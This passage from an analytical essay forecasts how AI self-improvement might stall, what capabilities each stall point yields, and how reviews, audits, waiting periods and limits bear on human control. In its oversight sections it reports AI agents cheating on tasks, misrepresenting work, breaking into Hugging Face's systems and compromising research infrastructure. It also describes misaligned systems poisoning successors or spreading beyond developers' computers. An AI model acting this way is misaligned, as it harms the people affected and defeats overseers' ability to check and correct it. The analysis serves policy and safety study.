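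The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the human's choice 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

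In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. The same difficulty would hold back a burst of self-improvement that could not run enough large experiments.

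OpenAI's figures show that its research uses AI heavily but still depends on people. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had, by its own measurements, met its goal of building an automated research intern. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of work by its research staff, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the staff. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. A human had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

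OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing code to run finished models.

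Such a gap slows a self-improvement loop. Suppose researchers divide their time equally between these two kinds of task, and an agent's success saves all of the human time on a task. Agents then cut the total work by about half, so the researchers get about twice as much done. But nearly four fifths of the remaining work is the kind of coding that agents are bad at. Even perfect monitoring would save only about a fifth of that remaining work, so the next large gain has to come from better coding.

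Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was writing most of the code. Even so, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads METR's assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic thinks a stall is possible but unlikely, because every capability it can measure has stayed on trend.

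### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A self-improvement loop can speed up research a great deal and still need growth in staff or chips to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues use their elasticity condition to test whether AI can now do without that growth. They estimate how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort for the loop to continue on its own.

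They estimate that a model scoring one point higher must add at least about 15% to research effort, or the self-improvement loop will weaken with each round. One more point requires about 15% more effective compute (1 divided by 6.5), and they assume that r is 1, so 15% better software takes 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

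The observed figure is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI's help grew over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 0.09.

Both numbers change easily. The table varies one assumption at a time.

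| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| Software improves 1.5-fold a year, so r is 0.4 | 38% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
| Human labour has only a third of the weight in research | 15% | 3% |

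Two of these changes put the loop above the threshold, and both are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite the estimate of tenfold software progress and expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The changes that put the loop further below the threshold are at least as plausible. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high and point out that labour is only part of research. The data are also mismatched, because the fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

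The October poll allows a crude check on whether the gain per point is rising. If the reported help grew from fourfold to twelvefold in seven months, while scores rose by about 17 points at METR's pace, each point added between 6% and 7%, which is no higher than before. But the two polls asked different questions in different ways, so this check can't rule out a rise.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same quantity another way. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of the extent to which better AI can substitute for more AI. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of research spending before the loop passed 15%. At 0.15, the loop could not pass 15% even if running them took up all research spending. No company has published its share, and the studies date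 from 2023, before coding agents existed.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both work at METR, as do Kwa and Cotra, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### What an approaching stall would look like

The most direct sign of a stall would be that successive doublings take longer. Under Forethought's rule for fully automated research on fixed hardware, each doubling of effective compute takes about 8% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 13% more if r is 0.8. After two doublings, the difference would be hard to see with measurements as uncertain as METR's. After six, the next doubling would take 61% as long as the first if r is 1.2, and more than twice as long if r is 0.8.

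Today's doubling times are harder to interpret because AI is still taking over more of the research. This shift can speed up progress even while the returns to research are falling, but it can't provide any further speedup once AI does all the work. Self-improvement could therefore look strongest just before full automation, when a company has few gains left from automating tasks. A fairer test would compare periods in which AI did about the same share of the research.

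Progress can slow for reasons other than diminishing returns. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20, 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and its use of compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Someone who saw only its models' scores might have mistaken the effect of this safety decision for a stall. Scores can also flatten because the tests have become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

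Generation times show how fast a company is progressing only when combined with the gain per generation. A company that gains nine points every four months and then switches to six points every two months speeds up from 27 points a year to 36. If the gain later shrinks to three points, the pace halves to 18 points a year, even though new models arrive just as often. Public release dates are a poor guide to either quantity. METR used the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic staff, because an unreleased model can already help build the next one.

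Research budgets could give an earlier warning of a stall than scores. If thinking cannot replace experiments, companies will spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments as AI makes thinking cheaper. If the two are good substitutes, the share spent on running AI researchers should rise instead. At OpenAI, the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026 but used more than $600 worth a day, at list prices, by mid-August. In November, Udinmwen reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day. But this spending started from a low level, so its growth may only reflect researchers adopting a useful new tool.

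The number of experiments is just as ambiguous. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of compute was also growing. Outsiders could tell whether AI gets more from a given amount of compute only if OpenAI published the number of experiments per unit of compute and some measure of how much researchers learned from each one.

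Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could release without giving much away:

- the compute used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast software is really improving
- research spending divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers
- the share of technical advances that AI produced

They also propose a trial that would test the 15% threshold directly. A company would give a better model to randomly chosen researchers and measure how much more they achieved than colleagues using the older model. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was rising or falling, which no survey has yet shown reliably.

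Even complete records would not show when improvement will stall because, as Ord argues, returns over a finite period cannot establish what later returns will be. Two companies could have matching scores, spending and generation times in every month so far, even if one is improving a part of the training process that will soon have no room for improvement and the other has 20 doublings left.

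## What AI systems each stall point would leave, and how they would be used

Whether a company has 20 doublings left matters because it affects what its AI could do by the end of them. No company has yet run a self-improvement loop until it stalled, so any account of the resulting AI rests on assumptions. It requires guessing how many AI researchers a company could run when the burst begins and how much each tenfold gain in effective compute would improve the AI.

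### The workforce at the start

Chan and colleagues estimate the AI workforce from tokens, the short pieces of text that AI systems read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a working day's output, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

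The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It is hard to decide how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which implies 80 million workers. GPT-5 used far more tokens than that on software tasks of known length, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI counted only work that AI could already do, so its estimate does not mean that AI could replace 7 million employees.

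### What each tenfold gain adds

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, converts effective compute into the number, speed and ability of AI copies. Greenblatt guesses that full automation would begin with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a million people. Much of that speed comes from working around the clock and coordinating better, while faster thinking contributes only a factor of five. Each copy would be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher.

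Each tenfold gain then gives about three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations more ability. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is about five above. Greenblatt worked out the result for a millionfold gain, and this table applies the same rates to the other stall points.

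| Doublings in the burst | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent number of people | Ability in research outside AI, relative to the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50 times | 1 million | 1 standard deviation below |
| About 3 | 60,000 | 60 times | 4 million | About equal |
| 10 | 600,000 | 100 times | 60 million | 2.6 above |
| 20 | 20 million | 200 times | 4 billion | 6 above |
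| 33 | 2 billion | 470 times | 900 billion | 11 above |

A burst of three doublings would add roughly what one new generation of models used to add. Greenblatt puts the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at 10 to 30 times the effective compute, and GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The bigger change would have come before the burst, when AI became able to do all of a company's research. Four million workers is a lot for one company but only about a thousandth of the world's workforce. Epoch AI thinks that even 7 million workers who could do any job would be too few to drive explosive economic growth.

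After ten doublings, each copy would do a year's work in less than four days. It would be as far above the best human scientist as someone in the top half percent of a profession is above the median. Forethought compares a gain of this size to the three years of progress between GPT-3.5 and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. That comparison probably understates the practical difference, because this gain would start from systems that already match top experts in AI research.

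After 20 doublings, one company's AI would do as much work as the world's human workforce, and do it better. Greenblatt thinks such systems would vastly outcompete humanity at any task limited by thinking. He gives them about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

It is less clear whether those systems would count as superintelligent, because that depends on which people they are compared with. The AI Futures Project requires an AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks. In a profession of two million people, six standard deviations is only 1.2 times the lead of the best over the median. The same six is twice the lead that the best few researchers at an AI company have over its median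 employee, which Greenblatt puts at three standard deviations. Forethought, citing the same conversion, puts it at three times a top expert's lead over a median one.

At 33 doublings, the last row of the table, comparing the AI with people is no longer useful. Greenblatt suspects that human ability reaches its limit seven to nine standard deviations above the median, and this AI would be 16 above, a figure that extrapolates the formula far beyond its evidence.

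### How uncertain the conversion is

Greenblatt calls the post unusually speculative. Exams and programming contests suggest that each tenfold gain adds about one standard deviation of ability. The training record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, suggests two to four, and the relationship between human brain size and IQ suggests up to six. At four per tenfold gain, ten doublings would produce an AI as able as the one in the table's last row, so the uncertainty about ability is as large as the difference between an early stall and a very late one.

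Measuring by rank instead of standard deviations gives slower progress. In Greenblatt's alternative, each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank in a profession 20-fold. An AI that started as the hundredth-best chemist would be only the fifth-best after three doublings. After 20 doublings, it would be roughly the best chemist from a million Earths. Greenblatt thinks that rank may fit better around the level of top humans but that it is too pessimistic beyond that level, since the best possible Go program would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

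Further gains in ability may also stop being useful. The best AI researchers achieve far more than ordinary ones, which suggests that extra talent still helps at the top of the human range. Nobody has observed ability beyond that range, and Greenblatt considers it plausible that returns fall sharply just past it.

The number of copies is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers are 20 times Greenblatt's starting workforce. Since each tenfold gain in the conversion multiplies total labour by about four, Greenblatt's company would need seven doublings to match that figure. Forecasters who agreed on the stall point could therefore still disagree about whether it would leave millions or tens of millions of AI workers.

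### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

The conversion spreads each gain over quantity, speed and ability, but a real burst might favour one of them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In 2025, an hour's debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. If a burst cut the GPT-5 cost a thousandfold, the same work would cost a cent or less. At the recent pace, that drop would take a little under three years.

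At that price, people would use AI for work that nobody pays for now, such as checking every line of a hospital's old software. But the AI would find only the kinds of flaws GPT-5 could already find. Regulators and customers would know what such a system could do, but would have to prepare for how many people were using it, including criminals, who would also get it for a cent.

A gain in capability is harder to prepare for than a gain in efficiency, because nobody has seen the new abilities or built tests for them. It might also spread more slowly at first if the best system needed expensive hardware. Deployment therefore depends as much on the kind of gain as on the number of doublings. Ten doublings of pure efficiency might transform call centres without solving medicine's open problems, while a few doublings of pure capability could solve those problems but leave call centres largely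 unchanged.

The two overlap but aren't interchangeable. A thousand cheap attempts sometimes solve a problem that one attempt can't, but Epoch AI noted in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI could not do no matter how much computing power it used.

### Strong in research, weak elsewhere

The self-improvement loop needs only capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. The broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy could therefore lag behind. AI might then find new materials through computational chemistry while messier work barely changed, and the table's last column would apply to mathematicians and programmers but not to managers or diplomats.

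Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is the likely outcome, because AI gets good at what it can practise. Code is unusual because the written record is the work itself, while for most jobs the record contains only descriptions and advice. Reading about negotiations, for example, is poor practice for negotiating. Better learning algorithms can't extract a skill from data that don't exist. Reed thinks simulation can't supply the data either, because no one knows what customers and voters want until they choose.

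Reed points out that AI developers currently add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week fixing a single failure in a model. Automated engineers could do the same work, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Working at 50 times human speed, each of 20,000 copies would need only a few hours for such a fix.

It would be harder for those engineers to know whether their training tasks resembled the real job. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard programming test. Programming is one of the easiest fields to check answers in, so the mismatch is probably worse elsewhere. A company that relied on its own tests could record 20 doublings and find on release that some of them had improved only the test scores.

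The main reply is that AI might learn on the job, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover methods that let it learn from very little data while in use, so that broad ability would follow soon after release. Reed doubts that a company could develop such methods without varied real problems to test them on. This is the main point of disagreement, and no burst has yet tested it.

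If Reed is right, keeping AI inside the company would stall progress in broad ability, and releasing it would restart that progress. The pace would then depend on how quickly businesses adopted AI and shared their data.

### Progress after a software stall

Companies would keep adding computers after self-improvement stalled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If hardware alone grew fourfold a year, effective compute would double every six months, so a company that stalled after ten doublings would reach 20 about five years later. But Anthropic already spends at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and five more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $40 trillion, more than the United States economy produces in a year. Hardware could keep growing that fast only if chips became much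 cheaper or AI greatly enlarged the economy.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and robots build more chips. The software loop is the fastest. Their estimates, which they call very rough, leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement, in doublings |
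|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 40 |
| Chip technology | Many months, to change factories and make new chips | 65% | 20 |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 17 with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops, chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. Past returns to research were higher for chips than for software. In chip production, doubling the number of robots can double the number they build, so even a small improvement in robot design makes growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% when chip production is added.

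They expect AI companies to automate software first, since these companies can learn from their own staff's work. Chipmaking would come later because much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice and its experiments happen in the physical world. Robots are further behind, and better control software wouldn't quickly produce more of them. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Denain and Rivière point out that factory workers have to make each robot from physical components.

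In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly for about ten doublings and then slows. Hardware-driven growth begins later, slowly at first, and eventually becomes extremely fast. Software progress could resume as better chips arrive. People living through the slow period might reasonably conclude that the explosion was over.

The length of that pause depends on where software stalls. After three doublings, AI might be little better than the best human chip designers, and factories would take about as long to build as they do now. After 20, Davidson and colleagues think AI could shorten the delays so much that the hardware loops would take over from software before anyone noticed a slowdown. An early stall therefore leaves more time, both because the AI is weaker and because the next acceleration is further off.

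Money and politics could lengthen the pause. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also note that obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips.

### What a company would release, and when

Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, where outsiders can see little. During a burst, a company would have strong reasons to keep new systems internal. The chips that serve customers could run AI researchers instead, and in the weeks it takes to prepare a model for public release, the company would already have built a better one.

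Even an ordinary release delay would then leave the public far behind a company's own staff. At the old pace, a model released three months after staff began using it is less than one doubling behind. In the growth model whose r starts at 1.2 and falls, the same delay would leave the public three to five doublings behind. Customers could therefore be a year or more behind, measured at the old pace, even if the company kept nothing secret.

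But a company that kept all its AI systems internal would lose customers' payments, which help to buy chips, and real-world use, which supplies the practice that Reed considers essential. It might compromise by selling small, cheap models while using its best system for research.

A stall would reverse these incentives. Running AI researchers would become less valuable as they found fewer improvements, so the company would earn more by using its chips to serve paying customers. A finished model would also stay current long enough to justify testing it. The end of a burst is therefore a likely time for a large release, even though research progress would look disappointing inside the company.

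After three doublings, that release would resemble any other new model. After ten, customers would receive three years of progress at once unless the company released it in stages. It could start with a system from early in the burst, watch how people used and misused it, and then release stronger ones. A stall makes this easier because the delay no longer puts the public further behind. After 20 doublings, there might be no general release. A company with four billion workers could earn more by entering other industries itself than by renting its AI to the firms already there. Reed thinks AI companies may choose this route even without a burst.

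### Time to adapt

When progress is spread over three years, people find each intermediate system's faults, retrain for other work and write rules before the next one arrives. The same AI delivered in seven months is just as capable when it arrives, but people have not had that practice in adapting. Cunningham and colleagues think a faster transition may be more costly. They compare it to the China shock, the rapid growth in Chinese imports that some economists blame for lasting harm to American manufacturing workers. AI also does not automatically speed up courts, regulators and legislatures.

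When AI progress stalls, a society may still have to adapt to the advances that came before. Suppose it can absorb 3.3 doublings a year, which was the pace of AI progress before the burst. If the burst delivers ten doublings in seven months, the society is eight behind when the burst ends. If progress then returns to the old pace, the society stays eight behind. If only hardware keeps improving, at two doublings a year, it needs about six years to catch up. Real institutions don't adapt at one fixed speed, and some would use AI to work faster. But they can catch up only if they adapt faster than AI improves, which a stall doesn't guarantee.

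Defences that need physical work would take longest. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, but an organisation that needs approval to install an update would still lose time.

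The most dangerous period for biological threats could come after the burst, when the AI could already help design a pathogen but factories were still preparing to make countermeasures. A company that waited to release such abilities until those factories were ready would remove much of the danger posed by its own customers, as long as nobody stole or reproduced the system. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because even a burst of three doublings could be dangerous if it made the AI better at biology before anyone had built safeguards against misuse.

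One can also argue that the effects would be slow at every stall point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because scientists must run experiments, manufacturers must set up supplies of specialised materials, and regulators must approve the results. If a drug takes one year to design and six to test, designing it instantly would save only one year out of seven, so patients would get it at about the same time whether the AI stalled after ten doublings or 33.

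This argument is convincing for drugs, power stations and factories, where thinking takes up a small part of the time needed. It is weak for software, finance and persuasion, where a finished idea can take effect the same day. More capable AI could find ways around the delays, for example by designing more informative experiments or choosing materials that factories already stock. Greenblatt's estimate of even odds of transformative technology within a year depends on such workarounds existing.

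The rules that slow AI's benefits may do little to slow its misuse, because attackers do not have to pass the safety trials that vaccine makers do. At any of the four stall points, digital effects would come first and physical benefits and defences would follow over years, but some harms could arrive before those benefits and defences.

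## What a stall means for human control of AI

Even if nobody misuses an AI system, it can cause harm by pursuing something other than what its developers intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned. People keep control of AI as long as they can see what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop or correct it if it isn't.

A stall gives people a chance to catch up, which could help them control AI. Whether they succeed depends on how capable the AI is when the burst ends, how fast it got there, and how long the slow period lasts. The answers for each stall point again rest on assumptions, mainly Greenblatt's rough conversion of doublings into numbers and ability.

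### Height, speed and duration

The effect of a plateau on human control depends partly on whether people can still judge the AI's work at that level. People can judge some work that they could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than inventing. A mathematician can follow a proof that they would never have found, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A plan for making the next AI system safe is much harder to check, because its faults may not appear until someone relies on it. People might therefore be able to check an AI's mathematics easily but be unable to check its safety work, which matters most for control.

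Two companies can reach the same level of AI capability with very different amounts of practice. Suppose each introduces a new model every three months. If one takes three years to complete ten doublings, it introduces 12 models, each less than one doubling better than the last. If the other takes seven months, it introduces about two, each some five doublings better. Ord warns that such large jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

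AI would probably keep improving during the slow period, because a stall only returns progress to about its old pace or below it. Suppose people can judge AI's work until it has gained eight doublings, and the burst stalls after six. If progress continues at the old pace of 3.3 doublings a year, AI passes the limit about seven months later. If only hardware improves, at two doublings a year, it takes a year. A stall just below the limit might leave a government too little time to pass a law.

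### Who could check the work

Human oversight of AI is already weakening. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They warn that people who take less part in research lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it. Today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. In one 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

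If AI self-improvement stalled after three doublings, the main difficulty for human control would be the amount of AI work to review. In Greenblatt's conversion, the company has the equivalent of four million workers who are about as good as the best human scientists. If 5,000 people reviewed their output, each reviewer would be responsible for the work of 800 of them. Reviewers could still check a random sample. If one job in a thousand contains a certain serious fault, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of turning up at least one case, provided that the reviewers can recognise the fault. Experts usually could at this level of AI capability. For a fault that occurs once in a million jobs, the same chance of detection would take about three million checks.

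After ten doublings, the AI is so much more capable than the best scientists that a reviewer may look straight at a fault and miss it, and checking a larger sample doesn't help. People would need AI to help them check, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. One approach is to use a system from early in the burst, which people could still assess, to examine a later one. The gap between the two keeps widening during the burst, but a stall slows or stops this, which gives researchers time to find out how well the method works. It may take several steps, with people using each system to vet a somewhat stronger one. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of a serious mistake, three steps have a 27% chance of at least one.

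After 20 doublings, the last system that people could assess directly might be 10 or 15 doublings behind, so they would have to rely mostly on evidence gathered during earlier doublings. Control would remain a problem even if the AI had good intentions. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A stall at 33 doublings would differ little, since people would have lost the ability to assess new systems directly long before then.

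### Whether a stall makes AI safe

AI that stops improving is unlikely to get out of hand if people can still judge its work. Developers can then test one system for months instead of a new one every few weeks, repair its faults and see whether the repairs last. If the AI can already do more than anyone can check when it stops improving, the stall keeps the problem from growing quickly but doesn't solve it.

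If self-improvement stalls at a high level, faults introduced along the way may also persist. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Suppose this happens after the fourth doubling of a burst that ends after the twelfth. Every system from the last eight doublings might then carry the fault, including the ones the company uses to look for it. The surest repair would be to rebuild from a system that predates the fourth doubling. The company could do that only if it had kept the old system, suspected that something was wrong, and was willing to temporarily give up eight doublings.

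A long plateau would give investigators more time, but it would also give businesses and governments more time to become dependent on a flawed system. Chan and colleagues also warn that capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. These networks could spread even if the systems stopped improving.

### Safety research during and after a burst

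The AI labour that improves AI could also work on making it safe. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may speed up safety research, and some evidence suggests it already does. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one did far better than two human researchers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models found a large share of them.

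Ord expects self-improvement to speed up capabilities work, which creates the risk, more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. One reason to agree is that capability research usually has a score to improve, while there is no agreed score for the most important safety question, whether a system would behave well when nobody can check. People also have to judge the answer themselves, because a company that lets an AI certify its own safety has already assumed the AI can be trusted.

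Even a modest need for human judgement could make safety research fall behind software progress. If people have to do a fifth of the work, safety research can't go more than five times as fast, however much AI labour the company assigns to it. In Forethought's middle case, software progress goes eight times as fast when full automation begins. Six months at those speeds would produce 48 months' worth of software progress and 30 months' worth of safety research, leaving safety research 18 months behind. If software then fell back to its old pace while safety research stayed five times as fast, the gap would close in four and a half months, but if both fell back to their old pace, it would stay at 18 months.

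The effect of a stall on human control depends partly on whether its cause also slows safety research. The most favourable case is a stall caused by running out of good ideas for improving AI software. Safety research relies on different ideas, so it could continue, and the company would have millions of AI researchers with little other work.

A stall caused by a shortage of experimental compute would be less favourable for human control. Researchers could still examine finished models, but they would struggle to test whether a new training method prevents a fault in large models. Safety and capability research would also compete for the same chips. A shortage of tasks with checkable answers could be worse still, because AI might remain excellent at programming but poor at judging whether the evidence for a system's safety is convincing. The historical estimates of r cover only capability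 research, so they can't be used to determine whether safety or capability research would slow down more.

### What a waiting period would buy

A company can also give safety research more time by delaying its own progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during those days.

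The value of waiting depends on how much progress would otherwise happen in that time. A labour-unit doubling takes three months at the old pace and about 11 days at eight times that pace.

| Length of the wait | Labour-unit doublings at the old pace | Labour-unit doublings at eight times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.2 | 1 |
| 60 days | 0.7 | 5 |
| 90 days | 1 | 8 |

Eight labour-unit doublings equal a year of AI progress. During a burst, a 90-day wait would therefore cover a year of progress at the ordinary rate, and a 14-day wait would cover a little under two months.

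But the company would still make some of that progress during the wait, because it could keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model is worth three labour-unit doublings, or eight times as much research labour. With Forethought's p of 0.3, the previous model would work at 54% of the new one's pace. The company would then lose about a week of progress in a 14-day wait, about 28 days in a 60-day wait, and about 42 days in a 90-day wait.

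Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait between models hopelessly inadequate. If people lose control after six more generations of models, six waits add 84 days, or less than three months. This generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei's view that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

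A wait limits how often a company can start using a better model, but not how much better each model is. The company could respond with fewer, larger jumps in capability, which Ord warns against. It could also release a series of slightly better models to its own staff, none of which would count as significantly more capable than the last.

### Limits, reports and audits

A limit on total progress would prevent both responses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Ord mentions monthly speed limits, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Any such limit requires a reliable measure of progress, which nobody has yet. Estimates of Anthropic's recent pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, so regulators could not have told whether the company was within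 a limit of twice the earlier pace.

Generation times are easier to measure. Ord suggests requiring companies to report them, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. If these times are still falling, or could fall much further, progress has more room to accelerate.

Chan and colleagues propose wider reporting to governments and outside auditors. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what holds them back. They would also explain how they decide to give a new system to more of their staff, where they use AI in important research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Existing reporting laws either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must report.

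Outsiders could also test systems before a company's own staff begin using them, or work inside the company permanently. Chan and colleagues compare permanent placement to the American nuclear regulator's practice of stationing inspectors at power plants. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. According to Parekh, the proposal would also let government or licensed testers block internal training and public releases.

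Companies have set some thresholds of their own. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration concerns the speed of AI progress, so a company could cross it during a burst that soon stalled. OpenAI also has thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, which depend on how capable a model is. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

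OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admitted that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as the safety arguments for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier models trained without internet access and the company could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. It also reviewed each model before staff began using it and again before public release.

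Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Parekh reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

In its November statement, OpenAI also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. This would amount to a deliberate stall at a capability level that people had chosen.

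These measures would not all matter at the same stall points.

| Measure | Stall after about 3 doublings | Stall after 20 doublings or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and outside audits | Catch faults and provide evidence of the stall | Most useful early, while auditors can still judge the systems |
| Review before staff use | Catches faults that experts recognise | Becomes unreliable as models outgrow the reviewers |
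| Waiting periods | Make little difference | Could add months or more for safety research |
| Limits on pace | Apply briefly | Prevent very large jumps |
| Limits on height | Probably never apply | Could stop the climb while people can still judge the work |

### Whether likely stalls make rules needless

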